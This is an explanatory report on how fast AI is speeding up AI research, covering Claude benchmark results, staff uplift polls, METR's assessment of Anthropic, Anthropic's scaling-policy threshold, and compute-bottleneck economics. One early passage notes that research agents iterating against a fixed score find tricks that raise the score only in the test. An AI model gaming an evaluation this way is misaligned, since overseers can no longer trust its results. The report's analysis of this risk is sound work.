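AI is best suited to tasks with a known goal and an automatic score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speed-up to real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing Claude with a person on the same code is more reliable, and by that measure Claude went from slightly behind to far ahead within a year.

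Research itself doesn't have such a score until someone creates one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

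The agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and built the scoring. But the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models, where an AI company would need it to work. Agents that can try hundreds of variations against a fixed score tend to find whatever raises that score, including tricks that work only in the test.

According to Anthropic, Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, which people did for it in that project. Its judgement on smaller decisions may be improving. The company collected 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the session up to that moment, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the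 time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. Nobody knows how often each kind of moment occurs in ordinary research, so the two percentages can't be averaged into an overall score. For now, they suggest that the models can offer a useful second opinion, but that a researcher would be unwise to follow it without question.

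### Researchers' estimates of their own speed

None of these tests covers a whole job, so forecasters keep asking researchers themselves, whose estimates have risen steeply. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a median self-estimated uplift of 2x among heavy users, with a mean above 3x. The March 2026 poll of 130 research staff gave a median of 4x. By October 2026, estimates in informal staff polls had reached 12x.

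The 12x figure came from a Slack poll in which people clicked an emoji to indicate how much the latest model had sped up their own work. METR described the polls in its assessment of Anthropic and treated them as very loose evidence. Even for the more careful March poll, Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than the 4x that staff reported, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

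If Anthropic's staff overrate their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in 2025, 12x becomes 8x and 4x becomes 2.7x. If the bias were constant, uplift would still have tripled between March and October. But the questions and respondents changed between polls, and there is no reason to expect a bias that METR measured on tasks of a few hours to stay the same when people judge their speed across their whole job.

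METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026, when it reviewed a company report on the risks of automated research. Anthropic had used that survey as part of an argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to automate research dangerously. METR concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier work had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

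METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, such as its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before full automation. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's analysis because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the company's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey. This kind of criticism applies equally when staff give high numbers, because a survey too weak to show that AI isn't transforming research can't show that it is either.

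Better wording would help somewhat. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked how much more *value* they created with AI, so that charts and tests they would never have made by hand wouldn't inflate the answer. Respondents still had to imagine working without AI, which many of them no longer remember well.

### The trade-off check

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, asks how much a company would give up to keep using AI, rather than how much faster AI makes its researchers. If AI really makes them seven times as fast, the company should be willing to give up a great deal. He uses 7x because he had earlier put that figure into Greenblatt's model to explain Anthropic's faster progress, and later came to doubt it.

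The chip calculation uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. Researchers who work seven times as fast multiply the rate of software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Cutting experiment compute to about 9% of its former level would divide the rate by 2.9 and cancel that gain. So with a 7x uplift, a company should prefer losing up to about 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI.

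Converting a speed-up into headcount requires one more assumption, because extra people help less than extra speed. Tadepalli's figure follows if the benefit of headcount grows with its square root, so that making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. A company could then dismiss 48 of every 49 researchers, or 98%, and the rest, using AI, would match the output of the original staff working without it. The table applies the same two rules to other uplifts.

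| Labour uplift | Researchers the company would sooner lose than its AI | Experiment compute it would sooner lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 41% | 27% |
| 2x | 75% | 57% |
| 4x | 94% | 82% |
| 7x | 98% | 91% |
| 12x | 99.3% | 95% |

Tadepalli finds the 7x row implausible and suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject it if asked. The Automated Coder milestone concerns only a company's software engineers, while a company with a 7x uplift would be close to valuing its AI more than its entire research staff. Forecasters who accept the Slack polls at face value should therefore say that the milestone has nearly arrived, but few do.

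OpenAI asked its researchers such a question, and Tadepalli uses the answers. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the rules above, the first answer implies an uplift of 1.34x and the second 1.29x. This close agreement is mildly reassuring about the conversion, although people who answer two similar questions in a row may choose similar numbers.

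Comparing this 1.3x directly with 7x or 12x is a mistake, however, because of the baseline. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and was already a capable coding agent. The OpenAI researchers were valuing the improvement since then, and the total uplift is that improvement multiplied by whatever GPT-5.2 already provided:

uplift over no AI = uplift over GPT-5.2 × uplift of GPT-5.2 over no AI

Nobody has measured the last term well. Heavy users at Anthropic claimed a 2x speed-up from Opus 4.5, which dates from about the same time as GPT-5.2. That would make the total 2.6x. Greenblatt's figure of 1.55x for Anthropic in April 2026, when staff had a stronger model than GPT-5.2, would make it about 2x. A total of 7x would require GPT-5.2 alone to have made researchers more than five times as fast, and hardly anyone at the time believed it had.

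Correcting the baseline shrinks the gap between the OpenAI survey and the Slack polls from roughly ninefold to about fivefold. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference between the companies, or between a median researcher and the enthusiasts who answer a Slack poll. Tadepalli suggests two other causes. The first is that people tend to generalise from an unusually productive week. He reviewed METR's assessment in eight hours, a job that would have taken him a full working week without AI, and was tempted to report a 5x uplift for his work in general. The second is that the unit may encourage large answers, since someone who readily picks "12x" might hesitate to claim a productivity gain of 1,100%.

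Questions about sacrifice also have faults, which probably make the answer too low. Giving up 40% of a team means losing particular colleagues and what they know, which a headcount formula doesn't account for. Researchers who are chronically short of chips may also be reluctant to give any up, even hypothetically. The conversion from sacrifice to speed-up is also rough. If headcount counted in full instead of by its square root, the 40% answer would imply 1.67x over GPT-5.2, and the total would be between 2.6x and 3.3x.

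Agent running time at OpenAI gives a crude check on the survey. In mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour in its research organisation. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, this would be like having about four times the staff, which the square-root rule would convert to an uplift of 2x. This agrees with the survey, but the agreement could be luck, because an agent's hour may be worth far more than a person's on some tasks and nothing on others.

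On Greenblatt's assumptions, an uplift of 2x to 2.6x would raise the overall pace of AI progress by roughly 30% to 45%, well short of the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. Either Anthropic's researchers gain far more from AI than OpenAI's researchers think they themselves do, or something other than AI's help caused much of that doubling.

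## The measured pace of progress at Anthropic

METR concluded that AI's help probably caused most of the doubling at Anthropic. It released its assessment on 5 November 2026, and Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. The assessment is influential mainly because METR's staff saw internal data that outsiders never had, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

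### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that adds Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model to this list. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

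METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose any removals and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers know only the general topics of this material, which were intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The main numerical evidence still public is a capability index called AECI.

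### How the index shows a change of pace

Benchmarks wear out as models master them, so no single test covers several years of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic modelled AECI, gets round this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k* for each benchmark, so that the scores come as close as possible to:

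expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so even models that never took the same test can be compared. Anthropic may use different benchmarks from Epoch AI. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI may include more coding and agent tasks and less high-end mathematics.

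METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A fitted rate alone can't show whether progress has sped up or simply jumped once. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year and continues at that pace for another year, except that one unusually good model adds 6 points halfway through. A straight line fitted to models spaced evenly over that year would rise by 19 points a year, 1.9 times the old rate. A forecast that extended the line would be far too high, because the jump would not repeat.

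Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and an unchanged pace otherwise. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because scores kept climbing quickly after the jump. Including the latest of them also raised the estimate from about 1.7x, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x.

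The result depends heavily on the method of analysis. Across the alternatives METR tried, the ratio ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, so under some reasonable choices Anthropic hardly accelerated. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the gap between that figure and the Anthropic-only 1.9x. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9x exaggerates the change. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to real progress and the Anthropic-only figure is the better one.

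### From 1.9x to "around twice"

METR's headline estimate is a judgement based on everything its staff saw, including AECI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

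A speed-up of anywhere from 1.3x to 3x is a wide range for a forecaster. If general AI were six years away at the old pace of research, a constant 1.3x speed-up would bring it in about 4.6 years, and a constant 3x speed-up would bring it in two.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. These low expectations make it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one. They are also a reason for some caution, since a noisy measurement that comes out higher than expected is more likely to be too high than too low.

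According to METR, the true acceleration could be greater than its estimate if, for instance, Anthropic is closer to automating its research than it appears. It could be smaller if factors other than AI contributed more than METR thought, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. A slow baseline would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration, and nineteen months is a short period from which to estimate a company's normal pace.

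### Saturated tests and missing evidence

METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right. Under the index formula, a gain in capability that raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, the second gain may disappear. Estimates for the newest models, which are needed to tell whether progress has sped up, therefore depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard.

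Saturation could push the estimate either way. Flawed questions cap scores, which makes strong models look closer together than they are and hides some of the acceleration. But if the few hard benchmarks left cover skills that Anthropic has recently concentrated on, the index will exaggerate the acceleration. Two weeks after the assessment, METR's staff described a similar difficulty with their own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

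Benchmarks also need tasks with clear right answers, and METR said it was uncertain how scores on such tasks relate to broader real-world ability. Performance on well-specified tasks could double while, for example, the ability to judge which research direction will succeed improves much less.

Revenue is one rough measure of AI's usefulness outside benchmarks, and it doesn't clearly show an acceleration. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. Most of that rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. Its revenue had long been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, and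 unreleased models earn nothing, so it could easily fail to reflect a recent change in research.

The redactions are harder to weigh. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. This is a natural reading because METR's headline figure is slightly above the index result and METR found the hidden material more informative. However, METR also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers, who had read it, were very unsure how to put it together.

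Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. METR has some incentive to stay on good terms with the companies it studies, but it criticised the redactions even though it acknowledged that it could lose access in future as a result. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone outside both organisations read the full version.

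### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A forecast based on AI's help with research depends on how much of a company's speed-up AI caused. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. The guess doesn't cover the first speed-up in late 2025, which METR thought other factors had probably influenced, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI are redacted.

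The 80% mostly reflects AI working with people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

Lifland and colleagues combine the 2x pace and the 80% share into a progress multiplier of about 1.7x. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, where successive speed-ups multiply, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.74x. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra pace instead would give 1.8x. They calculate that a multiplier of 1.7x is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

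Tadepalli's main objection is that METR did not also rule out faster growth in experiment compute. He puts numbers on this with Greenblatt's model. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its past trend would predict, and nothing else changed, then:

overall pace = 1/3 + 2/3 × 2^0.45 ≈ 1.24x

So extra chips for experiments could have produced about a quarter of the additional pace without any help from AI.

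Tadepalli's argument that faster researchers should get more chips can also be used to divide the credit for software progress between AI labour and experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, if AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the price of chips stays constant, the company gains by adding experiment compute until it has *K* times as much. Software progress is then *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, and AI labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

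Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's later post, attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, 36% to experiment compute and 20% to unknown causes. The first two shares come from applying the 55:45 split to METR's 80%. The table shows the progress multiplier each share would imply, calculated in the same way as the 1.74x above.

| Overall pace at Anthropic | Multiplier if AI's share is 44% | Multiplier if AI's share is 80% |
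|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's range) | 1.12x | 1.23x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.16x | 1.31x |
| 1.9x (AECI) | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| 2x (METR's judgement) | 1.36x | 1.74x |
| 3x (high end of METR's range) | 1.62x | 2.41x |

Tadepalli's version fits the evidence from OpenAI. In Greenblatt's model, a progress multiplier of 1.36x requires a labour uplift of only about 2.2x, within the range of 2x to 2.6x that the OpenAI survey suggests after correcting its baseline. A multiplier of 1.74x requires about 3.9x, which is above that range. If Tadepalli is right, researchers at the two companies could be getting similar help from AI, and the figures from Anthropic's staff polls would be far too high.

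METR's interviews lend his account some support. One researcher told METR that people at Anthropic were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code. Someone in that position would ask for more chips. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep adding compute.

The weakest part of the argument, as Tadepalli concedes, is the assumption that chip prices stay constant. Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them away from training and serving customers, so each addition should cost more than the last. If the cost of the next chip rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute, Anthropic would add far fewer chips, and AI labour would account for about 80% of the combined gain. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. He adds that if labour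 and compute are harder to substitute for each other than in Greenblatt's model, AI's share would stay below 75% even with a fourfold rise in cost.

Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips between uses. For this to explain giving AI 80% of the credit, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading lab neglected its main resource that much. Giving labour a much larger weight, around 90%, would also support METR's figure. But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which is hard to reconcile with labour mattering nine times as much.

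A defender of the 80% can reply that AI caused part of the rise in experiment compute. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, without AI it would have had neither the ideas nor the chips, and METR's guess could reasonably count both. The distinction still matters to forecasters because AI labour can expand as soon as a better model is ready, while experiment compute can keep rising above trend only as long as the company finds more chips. Tadepalli also concludes that limits on research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's 80% implies.

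His 44% is a prediction about what a sensible company would do. It implies that Anthropic has about 2.2 times as much compute for experiments as its old trend, presumably already steep, would have given it. Someone with the company's records could check that quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A series of such snapshots would show whether experiments are getting an unusual amount of compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

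No one has published the figures, but AI's share most likely lies between the two estimates. Experiment compute surely contributed something, but a company so short of chips is unlikely to have made the full adjustment within a year.

### Google DeepMind's return

If AI assistance now largely determines how fast a lab improves, the lab with the best internal models should pull away from the others. Tadepalli doubts this is happening, because Google DeepMind, which he had stopped counting as a serious competitor, has caught up. In spring 2026 its public reference point, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was far behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By November its Gemini 4 models were near the top of the benchmarks. DeepMind's own results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic, so it seems to have caught up without comparable help from AI.

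The comparison covers only public models, and Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind is probably still behind on internal ones. Anthropic's acceleration is also clearest in models it has not released, so a rival could catch up with Anthropic's public models even as its internal models fall behind.

If AI's help gives Anthropic a progress multiplier of 1.7x and DeepMind one of 1.3x, then over a year Anthropic would make 0.4 years' more progress than DeepMind, or about five months' worth at the old pace. DeepMind could make that up with more computing power, a few good ideas or a decision to release its models sooner. Its return is evidence against a decisive advantage from AI-assisted research, but it does little to show whether Anthropic's multiplier is 1.4x or 1.7x. The gap between the companies would be strong evidence about the multipliers only if the multipliers kept moving apart for several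 years, or if one of them rose very steeply.

### The twofold threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from more capable models, also uses a doubling to define its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

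On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was noticeably less sure of that rating, partly because models had saturated its best task-based tests. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

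The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

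The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. But a reader would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic is below the threshold, and "roughly two" to mean that nobody knows whether it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

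In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) had asked Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning of progress. The indicator behind the 1.97 figure is such a measure, though the public learned of it from METR rather than from Anthropic.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

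On pace alone, the public evidence is too close to call. METR's headline figure is at the threshold and AECI is slightly below it. METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. AI was already giving some help by 2025, so the pace before AI contributed much may have been slower than METR's baseline, which would put Anthropic further above the threshold. But the policy specifies the *fastest* sustained rate of that earlier period, which may be higher than an average like METR's, taken over nineteen months. The policy's wording favours Cotra in another respect, because Anthropic meets the pace condition as soon as it *expects* a doubling, and a company that "may imminently" reach one is close to expecting it.

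The dispute over experiment compute also bears on the condition on causes. If Tadepalli is right, AI labour caused less than half of the acceleration, and "compute or other inputs" caused much of the rest. Anthropic could then argue that it has doubled its pace without meeting the threshold. That argument would be awkward, because the policy requires only a plausible link to automated research, and METR's staff, after eleven weeks with the data, think the link is likely.

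## Whether experiments and unautomated work limit the speed-up

Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but it may not be able to double again. AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others, so the slower parts come to take up most of the remaining time. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow research.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up of a job when only part of it gets faster:

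overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose 80% of a 100-hour job becomes ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the job takes 28 hours and the overall speed-up is about 3.6x. Even if the 80% took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5x.

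The ceiling on the overall speed-up depends only on the share of work that doesn't speed up, and halving that share doubles the ceiling. Automating the first half of a job raises the ceiling from 1x to 2x, while going from 98% to 99% automation raises it from 50x to 100x. A few tasks that can't be automated can therefore invalidate a forecast that needs a hundredfold speed-up, though they hardly matter to one that needs only a doubling.

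### Newman's critique of *AI 2027*

The forecast in *AI 2027* depends on very large speed-ups. Its forecasters estimated that getting from a superhuman coder (AI that beats a company's best engineers at any coding task) to superintelligence would take human researchers more than a century without AI's help or more computing power. They expected AI to cut this to a few years. They estimated that research would run 5 times as fast with superhuman coders, 25 times as fast with superhuman AI researchers, and eventually 2,000 times as fast.

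Steve Newman objects in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such speed-ups are possible only if almost every detail of the process gets faster. Besides running experiments, building a model involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and much else. Newman imagines 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but no real help with the other ten, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed, so research can never go more than 100 times as fast.

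The forecasters had already answered a simpler version of this objection. They argued that even if AI did not speed up experiments at all, it could more than double the pace of research by choosing much better ones. Newman accepts that good choices can make up for some slow steps but doubts they can make up for all of them. He also expects AI to become good at choosing experiments relatively late.

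Ryan Greenblatt replied to Newman's post that the *AI 2027* milestones already include the skills AI is worst at. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researchers do, about 30 times as fast. In Newman's example, AI would then do even the ten hard-to-automate activities 30 times as fast as people, which raises the maximum speed-up from 100x to 3,000x. Newman, who had understood the milestones more narrowly, largely agreed. His remaining objection is that reaching such a broad milestone will take longer than the forecasters thought, or that coding AI will speed up research by less than five times before then. Both are reasons to expect automated research later, which matters a great deal for when general AI will arrive.

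Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed division between fast and slow work, but AI keeps taking over more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this shift formally. It treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Each 1% advance in AI technology gets more research out of the same computation and reduces by a fixed percentage the share of tasks that only people can do. In Amdahl's simpler model, if the human-only share halved every year, the maximum speed-up would double every year.

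This is a good reply in principle, but nobody knows how quickly the share is shrinking. Chan and colleagues note the lack of data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow the rest.

Uneven automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a model whose computation is split between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computation, making the improvable one ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55%, a gain of 1.8x. However efficient that process becomes, the total gain stays below 2x. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs. A forecaster who extrapolated from the burst would predict general AI too early.

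### Chips as the scarce input

Greenblatt asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast as a person. Pure mathematics would presumably speed up more than a thousandfold, since mathematicians mostly need to think. AI researchers also have to run experiments, so Greenblatt argued that if anything limits fully automated AI research, it has to be computing power.

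How tight that limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between researchers' labour and experiment compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computation to labour by σ%. A *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function turns that number into output:

pace of software progress = constant × (*a* × labour^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × experiment compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1) / σ

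*a* is the weight on labour, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra and Greenblatt use, which is the special case σ = 1. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and even infinite labour can't raise the pace above a fixed ceiling. The table shows how many times faster software progress becomes when labour grows but experiment compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
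|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | 266x | none |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| 2/3 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| 1/2 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |

With an elasticity of one half, the formula gives the same results as Amdahl's law for a job in which half of the work speeds up. The elasticity matters much more when the increase in labour is large. For elasticities from one half to 1, ten times the labour gives a speed-up of between 1.8x and 3.2x, while a thousand times the labour gives between 2x and 32x.

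Even if experiments and unautomated work limit the software speed-up enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, general AI could still arrive much earlier. Suppose software supplied two thirds of past progress, training compute supplied the rest, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. If software progress speeds up by at most 4x, overall progress can speed up by as much as 3x, and general AI could arrive in two years instead of six. With a 2x limit on software, it could still arrive in 3.6 years.

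### Two estimates from the same data

Critics of the intelligence explosion first relied on estimates from other industries of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this would cap software progress at about six times today's pace. But this is weak evidence about AI companies, because an AI company differs a lot from a factory that hires more workers without buying machines.

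Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimates for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of experiment compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. One version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

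The two versions differ in what researchers are assumed to need from their chips. In the first, they need raw computation. Its price fell steeply and companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute and labour can replace each other. In the second, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments rather than using more staff instead, which suggests that staff cannot replace them.

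The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and they concede that it could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio may not be right even for 2024, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Being wrong by the same factor every year would do no harm, so the error matters only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

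The high estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, while the low estimate barely moved. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on the speed-up, although with equal weights that ceiling would be above 300x.

The speed-up also depends on the weights given to compute and labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds. With that weight, ten times the labour makes software progress only 2.2 times as fast, even at an elasticity of 1.

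AI companies could settle much of this by experiment. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the existing evidence inconclusive, suggest also varying the amount of labour, perhaps using AI labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

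### Getting more from each experiment

Those who think the limit on the speed-up is high argue that researchers can learn much more from the chips they already have, most simply by running smaller experiments. A test at a tenth of the size uses roughly a tenth of the computation, so the same chips can run about ten times as many. This works only if the results of small tests also hold for large models. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on this. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases, and better methods might extend this to more cases, but a small test may still reveal little about a frontier model.

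Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments can't be as essential as the pessimistic estimate implies. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a fair point about the whole field but a weaker one about a single company, which may have kept up its number of large experiments by spending much more on them.

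Better choice of experiments could matter even more. Forethought reports a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Estimates of σ from wages and headcounts miss this effect because they measure the value of more researchers, not better ones. Greenblatt thought that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. Nobody can check that figure, because it extrapolates the gap between ordinary and excellent researchers far beyond the human range.

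More efficient code also lets a company do more with the same chips, though some of these gains have hard limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if low-level code already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, perfecting it can only double the speed. Algorithms have more room for improvement. When better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of capability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level. But if it uses the same gains to train a more capable model, experiments near the new frontier need as much computation as before. Whitfill and Wu leave algorithmic gains out of their count of frontier experiments for this reason.

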